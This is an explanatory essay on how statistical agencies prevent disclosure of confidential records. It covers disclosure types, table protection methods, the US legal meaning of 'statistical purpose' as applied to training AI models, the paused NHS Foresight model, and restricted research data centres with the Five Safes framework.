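# What statistical agencies can teach about public access to sensitive data and AI models

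## What statistical agencies promise and how published data can reveal people

A statistical agency is a public body that collects records about people, households and businesses to publish statistics about groups of them. The United States uses its census to apportion seats in Congress among the states, and governments and firms use official figures on jobs, health, schooling and crime to make plans. The records behind the figures are confidential, so an agency has two conflicting duties. It must publish figures detailed enough to be useful, and it must prevent anyone from using them to learn confidential information about an identifiable person or business. Statisticians call it a disclosure when someone does learn such information, and they call the methods that make this less likely disclosure avoidance.

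The United States divides its statistical work among more than 100 federal agencies, units and programmes, 13 of which exist mainly for that purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* (2024). The Census Bureau is the largest. *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (National Academies, 2024) also lists agencies for health, education, justice, labour, agriculture and tax statistics. Some of their records come from questionnaires, and others were first collected by another part of government to run its own programmes. For example, the Census Bureau builds some of its employment figures from state unemployment-insurance files.

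### Microdata and tables

Agencies keep what they collect as microdata, a file with one record for each person, household or business and a column for each answer. They derive all their other products from this file, and most of these are tables. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European agencies, distinguishes two kinds. Each cell of a frequency table counts the people or firms that share some characteristics, such as the unemployed residents of a region. Each cell of a magnitude table adds up a quantity, such as the turnover of all firms in one industry. Either kind of table can expose someone when a cell covers only a few people or firms.

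Agencies also release some microdata after removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers. This alone gives weak protection, because a record that combines age, occupation, family size and place of residence may fit only one person, and anyone who recognises that person can read the rest of the record.

### Why agencies promise confidentiality

The promise rests on professional ethics, law and self-interest. A United Nations principle of 1992 requires agencies to keep individual data strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. In the United States, the central legal rule for the census is section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code. It bars officials from using the information for anything except the statistical purposes for which people supplied it, from publishing anything that could identify the data of a particular person or establishment, and from letting anyone except sworn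 staff examine individual reports.

Even a table without names breaks the rule on publication if a reader can work out whose data a figure represents. The Census Bureau tells respondents, in *How We Protect Your Information*, that its staff swear an oath for life and that a violation can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. (Section 214, as shown on the Bureau's *Title 13* page, still gives the older maximum fine of $5,000, which general criminal law has since raised.) Businesses have the same protection as individuals, which is one reason statisticians speak of confidentiality more often than privacy.

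Agencies also have a self-interested reason to protect data, because they depend on people to respond and to tell the truth. Hundepool and colleagues attribute the quality of official data partly to respondents' trust that their answers will stay confidential. They state this link as professional experience and do not measure it. They add that agencies have begun to worry that readers who see very small numbers in a table may conclude it was not protected, even when it was. *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families, gives an example of distrust from current politics. It cites a Commerce Department employee who reportedly described a fear among immigrant families that "if they answer the Census they will be rounded up."

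### Three kinds of disclosure

US agencies use a classification set out in *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, an advisory body of government statisticians.

- Identity disclosure: someone attaches a name to a record. A neighbour looks through a public microdata file and recognises the only widowed veterinarian of 34 in the county.
- Attribute disclosure: someone learns a confidential fact about an identifiable person or firm. A county has one brewery, and the agency publishes the number of brewery workers in the county.
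- Inferential disclosure: someone uses a statistical pattern in the release to estimate a person's characteristic with high confidence. Income closely follows house prices, house prices are public, and a stranger estimates a homeowner's income.

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork and colleagues, 2026) quotes the brewery example from the economist Nathan Goldschlag, along with his second case, in which the county has two breweries. Most readers then learn little about either firm from the published total, but the owner of one brewery can subtract her own workforce to get her competitor's. Whether a figure is safe therefore depends on what its readers already know.

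The committee's primer, *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, has a similar example about people. In a table of Social Security benefits by county, one county has only two beneficiaries, both in the column for $40 to $59 a month. Anyone who knows that a certain resident draws benefits can tell the amount to within $20 without finding that person's record. The Social Security Administration's rules forbid tables that narrow a benefit to less than a $50 range.

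Not everyone counts inference as a type of disclosure. The European handbook recognises only identity and attribute disclosure, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gives two reasons why some US agencies do not worry about inference from tables and microdata. The first is that people use statistics to infer how one thing relates to another, so an agency that counted every inference as a disclosure could publish very little. The second is that these inferences describe groups and often predict individuals badly.

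In the standard example, medical studies established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, point out that researchers reached this finding before the man in their example was born. The studies did not include his record, so they cannot have disclosed it. They argue that calling the conclusion a violation of his privacy would turn science itself into an attack on privacy.

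The example also shows why agencies can measure disclosure better by comparing a release that includes a person's record with the same release without it. The smoker's risk looks the same in both releases, while the brewery's workforce looks different. The traditional approach instead compares what an outsider knows about a person before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this approach counts every useful finding as a violation.

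Some cases remain hard. A fact about a group of two, like the beneficiaries in the small county, is in effect a fact about each of them. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology also keeps inference on its list to cover associations so close that a statistical model can predict an individual's value almost exactly.

### Why a release is permanent

An agency can end a researcher's access to confidential records. Once it has published data, it can correct a figure or take a file off its website, but it cannot recall the copies other people have made. A later change of policy does not undo a publication either. When the US Commerce Department changed its disclosure avoidance rules in June 2026, the new rules applied only to new products, as the Census Bureau explained in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), and the 2020 census tables stayed as they were.

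Meanwhile, the protection on published data grows weaker. Before a release, an agency's staff write what Hundepool and colleagues call a disclosure scenario, which describes the outside information an intruder might have and how the intruder would use it to identify someone. The staff can describe only the information and tools they know about or can foresee, but the published file will still be available twenty years later, when intruders may have others.

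*Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations* (Bailie 2026), written at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, describes three changes that help such an intruder: computing power has become cheap, researchers keep developing new methods of attack, and the amount of personal data online has grown enormously. The growth in online data contributes to what Bailie calls the mosaic effect, in which someone combines many harmless pieces of information into a revealing whole. A microdata record without a name may be safe until a commercial database appears that lists the same birth date, postcode and occupation alongside a name. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, the data and computing power available outside statistical agencies now far exceed the agencies' own, and conventional protections are too fragile to cope. That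 article defends the new system the Census Bureau adopted for 2020, so its judgment of the older methods comes from one side of a dispute, but its point about resources is much less controversial.

An agency also adds to the risk each time it publishes a new table, because readers can combine it with earlier ones. The National Academies caution that checking each release separately may not be enough to estimate their combined risk. In the extreme case, a reader can treat a large set of exact totals as a system of equations and solve it for the individual records.

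### Five ways to protect a small table

Agencies can change what they publish in several ways, and a small invented table can show how each works. Suppose a village has 79 adult residents and the agency wants to publish how many receive income support.

| Age | Receives support | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| 40–64 | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 57 | 79 |

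Everyone in the village knows its one resident over 65, and anyone who reads the last row learns that she receives support.

Coarsening means publishing less detail. The agency could merge the two older groups, so that the table shows 10 recipients among 41 residents aged 40 and over, or round every figure to the nearest five. Merging the wrong groups can still reveal too much. In the Social Security example, the county with two beneficiaries had a neighbour whose 16 beneficiaries all received between $40 and $79. Merging the two would still have placed every beneficiary within a $40 range, so the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology pairs the small county with a more varied one.

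Suppression means withholding a figure. If the agency blanks only the 1, a reader can recover it by subtracting 12 and 9 from the column total of 22. To prevent this, the agency would also have to blank the 0 beside it and both figures in the row above. The totals would then be equally consistent with the woman receiving support or not receiving it. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* calls these extra blanks complementary suppressions. Protecting one person here takes four blanks, and when the same figures feed other tables, the gaps spread to those tables too, a problem that North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), describes as cascading.

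Under swapping, the agency exchanges some attributes between similar records before it makes any tables. It might exchange the woman's village with that of another woman over 65 who receives no support, and the last row would then read 0, 1 and 1.

Noise means random changes to the records or to the published figures. A 1 might become a 3 and a 0 might become a 1, so a reader could not tell how far any single figure was from the truth.

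To make synthetic data, the agency fits a statistical model to the villagers' records and uses it to generate artificial ones. These resemble the real records as a group, but none matches an individual villager. The agency then publishes the artificial records or uses them to make its table.

Coarsening and suppression remove information, but what remains is true at its stated precision. Swapping, noise and synthetic data keep the table's detail but deliberately make some of it wrong. The Census Bureau now classes all three as noise infusion, which the June 2026 order bans from the bureau's new products.

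No setting of these methods gives both full detail and full protection. Hundepool and colleagues picture the choice as a graph with risk on one axis and usefulness on the other. Publishing nothing gives the lowest risk and the least usefulness, while publishing the original records gives the most of both. Between these extremes, an agency sets the highest risk it will tolerate and looks for the method that keeps the data most useful within that limit.

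### Access, review and alteration

Besides altering the figures it publishes, an agency can control disclosure by restricting who sees the data. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology distinguishes restricted data from restricted access and notes that agencies often combine the two. Each can compensate for the other, so a file that anyone may download needs heavy protection, whereas a researcher who has signed a binding agreement and works in a secure room can use much more detailed records. The researcher's results can also disclose information, just as a published table can, so staff check them before they leave the room.

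These levers now matter to people who have never worked with official statistics. Governments hold health, tax, education and census records that cover whole populations, and AI developers would like to train models on them because much of this information is not on the public web. Federal policy has long favoured wide use of public data. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) quotes the White House budget office, which in 2013 called open federal data "a valuable national resource and strategic asset". That description applied to data that agencies make openly available, not to confidential records.

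Training a model on confidential records also creates a new output that can leave the agency. The model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone who has them can run and study it freely. Once a developer publishes the weights, they are as hard to recall as a published table. Statisticians already face a smaller version of this problem with regressions, which are formulas that predict one characteristic from others. A regression can reveal one person's answer even though it summarises a whole population. If the analyst gives it a separate term for every combination of age, sex and place, its prediction for each combination is the average answer of the people in it, so where a combination contains one person, the prediction is that person's answer. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology tells agencies to examine regressions of this type before releasing them. Bailie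 treats a machine-learning algorithm, like the making of tables, as a process that turns confidential records into an output. Large AI models contain far more numbers than any regression, and they can memorise some of the records they were trained on.

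## What counts as a statistical purpose, and whether training an AI model does

Before an agency considers the technical question of whether a trained model could expose the people in its training data, it has to determine whether it may legally use its records for training. The law may forbid this even if nothing would ever leak. In the United States, the answer depends largely on whether training a model counts as a statistical purpose.

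### The legal definitions

The term "statistical purpose" comes from the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and replaced with a revised version in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. The current definitions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2022).

- A statistical purpose is "the description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups", carried out "without identifying the individuals or organizations that comprise such groups". The term also covers developing, running and maintaining the methods, procedures and information resources that support such work.
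- A nonstatistical purpose is "the use of data in identifiable form" for anything else. The act's examples are administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement and judicial purposes that affect "the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent". Releasing confidential statistical data in answer to a freedom-of-information request also counts.
- Data are in identifiable form if someone could reasonably infer whom they describe, "by either direct or indirect means". Removing the names is therefore not enough.

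When an agency collects data under a pledge of confidentiality and for statistical purposes only, its staff and agents may use the data only for those purposes. Agents are outsiders, such as university researchers and contractors, who agree in writing to obey the confidentiality laws and work under the agency's control. An AI company's engineers could in principle become agents, but they too could use the data only for statistical purposes.

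Under the U.S. Code, an officer, employee or agent commits a felony by wilfully disclosing protected information to someone not entitled to it, knowing that the law forbids the disclosure. The maximum prison term and fine are the same as for census staff. The clause covers only disclosure, so an official who used the records to choose targets for an investigation but showed them to nobody would break the rule on use without committing this crime.

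Title 13 also bars anyone from using a census return as evidence in a legal proceeding without the respondent's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*.

### Why the law separates statistics from administration

The idea behind CIPSEA appeared in *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), 25 years before Congress passed the law. The report came from the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which Congress had created in the Privacy Act of 1974 to examine how government and business handled personal records. It proposed functional separation, the principle that nobody should use an identifiable record collected for research or statistics to make a decision about the person it describes.

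The separation allows data to move only from administrative to statistical use. For example, the Census Bureau may use states' unemployment-insurance files to produce employment figures, but a state may not use someone's confidential answers to a Census Bureau survey to decide that person's benefit.

Congress gave its reasons in the act's findings. A pledge of confidentiality assures people that their information "will not be used against such individuals or organizations in any agency action", and Congress agreed with the agencies that statistics get worse when trust declines. For example, someone who works for cash can report that income truthfully in a survey only if the tax office will never see the answer.

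### How purpose differs from security and consent

Keeping a record secure does not make every use of it lawful. In the previous section's example of a village with one resident over 65, the agency might keep her record on a well-guarded server. If an analyst used it there to estimate how many older people in the region receive income support, that would be a statistical purpose. If a benefits inspector used it there to check whether she was entitled to her payments, the use would be unlawful, even though the record would be just as secure. The Five Safes, a framework that many secure research centres follow, therefore has separate criteria for a project and its setting.

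A statistical purpose does not depend on consent either. US residents must answer the census, and the Census Bureau may use their answers for statistics without their consent. Consent matters when an agency wants to disclose identifiable data for some other use. CIPSEA allows this only if the respondent gives informed consent, the agency's head approves, and no other law forbids the disclosure.

An agency can also collect data for nonstatistical uses if the law allows it, but it must keep those data clearly distinct and tell the public beforehand. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal law separately requires agencies to inform respondents "fully and accurately" about the purposes and uses of a survey. These duties make it hard to add a new use later, and most of the records that would interest an AI developer come from people who answered before anyone had proposed training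 a model on them.

### Four models under the definition

A model that forecasts regional hospital demand has a statistical purpose. An agency trains it on past admissions to estimate how many beds each region will need next winter. Managers' decisions based on the forecast will affect patients, but the forecast describes a region, and nobody uses it to decide what care a particular patient gets. The agency would still have to check the forecasts for very small areas, where an estimate might describe one known patient.

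A model that scores named people for fraud has a nonstatistical purpose, because investigators use the score to choose whose benefit payments to examine, and that affects the benefits of an identifiable person. The purpose is still nonstatistical even though the score is an estimate and the model learned to produce it from data about a large group.

A model that codes survey answers has a statistical purpose, even though it also makes a prediction about each individual. For example, it might turn a job description such as "I fit boilers" into a standard occupation code. The codes go into tables about the workforce, so the model is one of the supporting methods that the act expressly includes. The same is true of a model that finds duplicate records or corrects impossible ages. If a benefits office used the same occupation model to check what claimants had said about their work, that use would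 be administrative.

The definition is least helpful for a general model that an agency trains on confidential records and releases to anyone. Some users might study public health with it, and others might set insurance prices or screen tenants. CIPSEA requires exclusively statistical use, which an agency cannot guarantee for a model it has released. Agencies do not control how readers use published tables either, but releasing a model is comparable only if nobody can infer from its weights whom any of the information describes. The US National Institutes of Health has been unwilling to assume this about genomic data and restricts the sharing of generative models trained on its controlled collections.

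### Is training itself statistical?

Training a model resembles statistical work. A program gives the model many records, measures how far its predictions are from the real values, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. It repeats this until the weights capture patterns that hold across the whole group. Fitting an ordinary regression works much the same way with fewer weights, and statistical agencies have run regressions for decades. The act also lists models among the resources that statistical activities include.

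The wording of that list weakens the argument, however. It covers developing methods or resources "that support those activities", meaning the work of describing the economy, society or the natural environment. A model therefore qualifies only if it supports that work, and a fraud model does not. Memorisation is also a problem, because if someone can recover individual records from the weights, the training has not described a group "without identifying" its members.

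The opposing view is that a model's intended use determines whether training it serves a statistical purpose. An agency that trains a model so that officials can score people would then have an administrative purpose from the start, even if the calculation closely resembles research. This view fits the promise Congress described, since a respondent told that an answer is "for statistics only" would hardly expect it to help build a tool for investigators.

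But intended use is a difficult test to apply. Officials can change their minds after training, and different users of one model may have different aims. The test could also classify too much as administrative. Insurers use official death rates to set the premiums of individual customers, and nobody concludes that publishing them is an administrative act. The same could apply to a fraud model that an agency trained on survey answers, if investigators used it only on people who had never taken the survey. They would be using a pattern learned from the respondents, as doctors use the link between smoking and cancer, and their decisions would not affect any respondent.

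The text of the act fits a test that combines the two views. The agency must be training the model to describe groups or to support such descriptions, and the result must not identify anyone. Under this test the hospital and coding models qualify, but the fraud model does not, even when the people it scores were not in the survey. Death rates remain acceptable because the agency compiled them to describe a population. The general model fails unless the agency can name a statistical purpose for building it and show that the weights identify nobody. This is an interpretation, since the act does not mention machine learning. However, the act lets the director of the White House budget office issue rules or guidance on what its terms mean, so the government could clarify the point without a new law.

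### Foresight: a secure setting and a disputed purpose

A dispute over purpose has already halted a large training project in England. Researchers at University College London and King's College London developed Foresight, a generative model that uses past events in a patient's medical history to predict the next one, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission, much as ChatGPT continues a text. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the model's training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, of over 40,000 types, between November 2018 and December 2023.

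The researchers trained the model under strict security in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers analyse records stripped of names and other direct identifiers. The data and the trained model stay there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to either.

Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold most patients' long-term medical histories. Each practice is the legal controller of its own records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), so GPs answer for how others use them. During the pandemic, the NHS began to collect GP records centrally for work on Covid-19. Foresight obtained its data through an agreement with a consortium of universities. The agreement's title in the minutes of NHS England (2025) begins "COVID-IMPACT-UK. Health conditions and COVID19".

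The researchers announced the model on 7 May 2025. Within weeks, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known that data collected for Covid-19 research "was being used to train an AI model". The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

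NHS England paused the project on 29 May, and the pause became public in early June. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of its advisers' meeting on 5 June, records that its data protection office had begun a review and that researchers could not start new projects under the agreement.

CIPSEA does not apply in England. The dispute there concerned a related principle of UK data protection law, that an organisation should use personal data only for the purposes for which it collected them or for compatible ones. The law makes allowances for research, but the GP records came with narrower terms. The researchers could argue that they had kept to those terms, because the project's registered title described a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic" and NHS England listed uses beyond Covid-19 as a future aim. Critics could answer that a model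 able to predict any of 40,000 types of event is a general medical tool, whatever the project's title.

Before the work began, no independent body had judged whether training a generative model fell within the Covid-19 purpose. In *Medical Records*, Merron (2025), a health minister, told Parliament that independent advisers had reviewed the overall agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022. They had not reviewed the individual projects, which went to the consortium's own oversight committee, where the NHS had one representative.

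An NHS England spokesperson, quoted by DESIblitz, also said that the training data were anonymised and that data protection law therefore did not apply, which would make the purpose irrelevant. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint from a campaign group that has long criticised NHS data sharing, disputes this. NHS England had replaced each patient's identity with a code, and the regulator's guidance treats such coded records as personal data. The complaint gives the example of a woman with three or more children, whose record still contains the dates on which she gave birth. Those dates are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knows them could find the rest of her medical history. The campaigners have the stronger case here, because a record that keeps exact dates for a whole medical history is easy to recognise.

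The project does not appear to have restarted. NHS England's page on it, last edited in July 2025, still described it as "currently paused" in July 2026. medConfidential's *Annex 1* (2026) calls the project "collapsed", but medConfidential is an opponent of it. The regulator corresponded with NHS England about the model but withheld part of the letters when someone requested them, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). Neither body seems to have published a finding on whether the training was lawful.

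Foresight would also be hard to classify under the American definition, and its security measures don't help classify it. NIHR Maudsley BRC's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), described predictions for "patient groups", which would make the model similar to the hospital forecast. But it also suggested that early predictions could allow "targeted intervention". If that meant choosing individual patients for treatment, the use would be nonstatistical, even though it was meant to help them.

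### When a government changes the rule

A government can also widen the permitted purpose. In November 2025 the UK health department was planning a formal direction, "GP Data for Consented Research", that would open the pandemic records to research unrelated to Covid-19, according to a Digital Health report summarised by MediFormatica. As its title indicates, that plan relies on patients' consent, but governments have at other times removed a limit without asking for consent.

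In the best-known case, the US Congress passed a law in March 1942, the Second War Powers Act, that let the Secretary of Commerce give census information to other departments for use in the war, despite earlier promises of confidentiality. The government was then forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and into camps. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later found in archival records that the Census Bureau had given the army tables of where Japanese Americans lived, in some cities block by block. In 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The wartime power lapsed in 1947, and the earlier confidentiality protection returned.

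The bureau could hand over the names only because Congress had changed the law. The tables are a bigger problem for a purpose rule, because they named nobody and the bureau needed no new power to make them. They would probably still count as statistical today, since CIPSEA protects identifiable respondents and a count of residents on a block describes a group. A model that predicted where members of a minority live could also count as statistical and do the same harm.

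More recently, the US government has set out to combine the records it holds for administrative purposes. Executive Order 14243 of March 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" and to help agencies share and consolidate them. In April the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed a memorandum on supplying taxpayers' addresses for immigration enforcement. In May the Department of Agriculture cited the order when it asked states for food assistance applicants' names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers, and a group of states sued.

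The order applies only as far as the law permits, so it does not override CIPSEA or Title 13. A president would need Congress to do that, as in 1942. But tax and benefit files were collected for administrative use, and no promise of exclusively statistical use covers them. Other laws protect them, with exceptions that CIPSEA lacks. So an agency may be able to train a fraud model on the incomes people reported to a benefits office, even where the law bars it from using the incomes the same people reported in a confidential survey.

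## Restricted data centres: letting vetted researchers work on confidential records

Agencies keep their most detailed microdata in restricted data centres because even a researcher with a lawful statistical purpose can be careless with the records. These centres are secure rooms or remote systems where approved researchers can analyse the records but cannot take them away. British organisations call them trusted research environments. The main American network had 37 sites in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. The bureau runs the sites with universities and other research institutions, and several other agencies offer their data there.

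### One project from application to results

Suppose an economist wants to know whether new highways help small factories survive. Published tables give her the number of factories in each county, but she needs to follow individual factories from year to year. The Census Bureau has a confidential file for this, the Longitudinal Business Database.

She finds it in the online catalogue of the Standard Application Process, which researchers use to request confidential data from any of the 16 federal statistical agencies and units. Before the process began in December 2022, nearly every agency had its own form and rules (Garnier 2026, *One Front Door, Years in the Making*). Congress required a common application, with common criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, in the 2018 law that also revised CIPSEA.

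The National Science Foundation, which hosts the website, lists the questions in its *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026). The economist must explain why only confidential records can answer her question. She sets out her method in three to ten pages and describes in advance the results she will want to take out. She must also show that the project will benefit the Census Bureau, because Title 13 lets the bureau swear in outsiders only to help with its own work. The bureau accepts 13 kinds of benefit, including better data, so she might offer a list of factories whose recorded closing dates look wrong.

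The Census Bureau advises applicants to talk to the administrator of their local centre before they write any of this. Most of its business data contain federal tax information, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will probably have to approve the project as well.

The agency can approve the application, reject it or ask for changes. If it rejects the application, it tells the researcher which criteria she failed to meet, according to the *SAP Review Criteria* of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which manages the process. The public can look up the title, abstract and researchers of every approved project.

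Once her project is approved, the economist must pass a background investigation and must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. She then swears an oath and receives Special Sworn Status. According to *The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026), her duty of confidentiality lasts for life, and she faces the same fine and prison term as the bureau's staff if she discloses anything. The status covers only her approved project and the files listed in it, and browsing other records out of curiosity is illegal.

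She can now enter the room with a badge, but she may not let anyone else in, even a cleaner or a researcher who has forgotten a badge. She works at a thin client, a terminal with no hard drive. It displays a session running on servers in Bowie, Maryland, where the records stay, and sends back only her keystrokes and mouse movements, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. Cameras monitor the room, and bureau staff log what she does on the system. She has no internet or email and may not bring a laptop or a memory stick.

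These barriers also prevent the economist from loading outside files herself. To add a public list of highway openings, she sends it to the administrator with a form, and the bureau's data staff copy it into her project. If she did not mention the list in her application, the bureau first decides whether the project needs it. She submits her own programs the same way, and they must not contain any data.

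When she has results, she asks the bureau to release them. Staff check them under the rules described in the next section, then email her the approved files. The bureau tells researchers to allow at least six weeks for this. Until the bureau releases her findings, she may not discuss them outside the centre, even with a co-author who has taken the same oath. Her handwritten notes stay in the room. She may not even mention that a particular factory is in the data, because the bureau counts that as a disclosure.

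Before the researcher gets her final results, she must certify how the project benefited the bureau. She must also give the bureau a working paper and a technical report detailed enough for others to repeat the work.

### Waiting times, pauses and fees

Agencies received 1,191 applications between the launch and the end of 2025, including 317 in 2025, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The two earlier years therefore averaged about 437 each. By September 2024, agencies had approved 76% and turned down 24%, Madray reported in a presentation on the process.

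In 2025 reviews took an average of 53 days when one agency was involved, within the official limit of 84 days, and 129 days when several were, within the limit of 168. Some data also need approval from a body outside the system, such as a state government. Those reviews have no time limit and have averaged 196 days since the launch.

These figures exclude the time an applicant spends making changes and the background check, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) warns can take several months. If the check takes three months, an applicant with an average single-agency review waits almost five months to see the first record.

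Staff shortages can stop access altogether. Four agencies paused or postponed applications in 2025, which NCSES gives as one reason for that year's lower numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics went furthest, suspending access in July to all but six of its restricted datasets and cancelling nearly all the projects using the others, including some already under way. The IRS statistics division approved projects in 2024 but could not bring the researchers in because of a freeze on personnel work. The National Center for Education Statistics paused its reviews in March 2025 and was still turning applicants away in June 2026, according to the NSF. Researchers can keep using a public file they have downloaded whatever happens to the agency's budget, but they can use a restricted data centre only while it has staff to run it. If agencies publish less detail because of the Commerce Department's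 2026 ban on noise, more researchers could turn to the centres.

The cost depends on the agency and the site. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* states that the bureau does not charge researchers directly for its own data. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 a project and may add $1,800 for sworn status. Host institutions often charge much more. *Data Access Fees*, from the University of Pennsylvania's centre (PFSRDC), puts the customary charge across the network at $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, though the university's own researchers pay nothing.

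### The Five Safes

The controls on the economist's project fit the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in 2003 for its own research centre. Statistical agencies in Australia, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway now use it to describe their centres. In *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, Green and Ritchie (2023) phrase each of the five parts as a question. Each part guards against a different failure.

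- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? Without this check, a competent analyst in a secure room could do work that is unlawful or of no public benefit, like the benefits inspector in the previous section.
- Safe people: can the agency trust these users? Some will not know how to handle confidential data, and others will know the rules but take short cuts.
- Safe settings: how well does the environment protect the data? A good setting keeps intruders out and stops authorised users from making ordinary mistakes, such as copying a file to a laptop that someone then steals.
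- Safe data: is the level of detail right? An agency that supplies exact birth dates to a project that needs only age groups makes any later mistake worse.
- Safe outputs: could the results identify someone? Even a careful researcher can produce a figure like the workforce total for the county with one brewery.

An agency can relax one control if it tightens another. A file published on the internet has to rely on safe data alone. A restricted data centre also has strict controls on projects, people, settings and outputs, so it may need to remove only names and other direct identifiers from the data.

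The Five Safes framework sets no threshold for any of its five dimensions. In *Not Fit for Purpose* (2020), Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts called it "fundamentally flawed", partly for this reason. They argued that it uses the language of safety but gives an agency no reason to prefer strong technical protection to weak. They also objected that it treats disclosure risk as fixed and does not require agencies to reassess the data.

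Ritchie, who helped to develop the framework, and Green reply that the critics have read "safe" as an absolute standard and then shown that no such standard exists. They describe the five parts as "scales, not targets". An agency decides how strict to be on each one and then judges the combination. They agree that the framework guarantees nothing, because an organisation could answer all five questions badly and still be using the Five Safes. They call one British public body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless.

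The reply deals with the word "safe", but two agencies can still ask the same questions about the same file and reach opposite answers, and the framework does not show which is right. The federal centres address this with specific rules, such as a minimum number of people or firms behind every published result. The objection about time also stands, because an agency has to decide for itself when to re-examine an old file. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation calls the framework "a huge success story" in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, but it has also recommended a review.

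### A room, a remote desktop or code sent to the records

A secure room protects records well but is inconvenient for researchers who live far away, so many agencies also offer a remote desktop, sometimes called a virtual enclave. Researchers connect from elsewhere to the same kind of session, and the records stay on the agency's servers.

The federal centres allow remote work under strict conditions, listed in the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*. Newcomers must start their first project in a physical centre. After that they may work from one approved space at home, which an administrator inspects by video at least once a year. Anyone who moves house loses remote access until the bureau approves the new space. Every dataset in the project must also be eligible. As of April 2025, six partner agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center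 for Health Statistics, did not allow remote work on their data. The Department of Agriculture is less strict and lets approved researchers connect from their own computers through a web browser.

In a third design, researchers never see the records. A team at the University of Oxford and its partners built one such system, OpenSAFELY, in 2020 for research on Covid-19. It uses the records of patients in England, which stay in the data centres of the companies that supply software to GP practices. A researcher writes a program outside the data centres and tests it on invented records with the same structure. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records, and staff check the results before release. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of every program it runs, so outsiders can see how researchers have used the data. In its first large study, published in *Nature* in 2020, researchers used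 the records of 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of Covid-19.

| Form | What the researcher sees | How confidential information could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Individual records on a terminal | The researcher remembers a record, or a published result identifies someone |
| Remote desktop | The same records on a screen at home | As in the room, and someone could photograph the screen |
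| Code sent to the records | Results only | A result identifies someone, or a program copies records into its results |

The third form makes it harder for researchers to find errors in the data. An analyst who can look at records may notice that a hospital has entered some weights in pounds and others in kilograms. The invented records will not contain that mistake, so an OpenSAFELY user has to think of it in advance and write a test for it. The design works much better for large collections in a standard format, where many researchers can reuse the same programs, than for an unfamiliar file.

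### What access has done for research

Critics of restricted data centres have called them costly and cumbersome, while supporters have promised better research and policy. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) examines these promised benefits by studying economists. It uses the gradual growth of the federal network, which opened 31 centres in different places between 1994 and 2019. It compares empirical economists' publications before and after a centre opened at their university with those of similar economists elsewhere. The comparison adjusts for each person's usual output and for yearly changes at universities of similar standing.

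When a centre opened, economists at its university increased their use of confidential data by 116% to 118% of the sample average. They also published about 18% more articles in top-ranked journals, and policy documents cited their work more often.

The centres probably caused much of the increase. Nagaraj and Tranchero found no upward trend in research output or hiring at the host universities before the centres opened, and they report that sites were chosen partly for geographic balance. The effect remained when they compared empirical economists with theorists at the same universities, who had little use for the data. It also appeared at nearby institutions and was stronger the closer an economist was to a centre.

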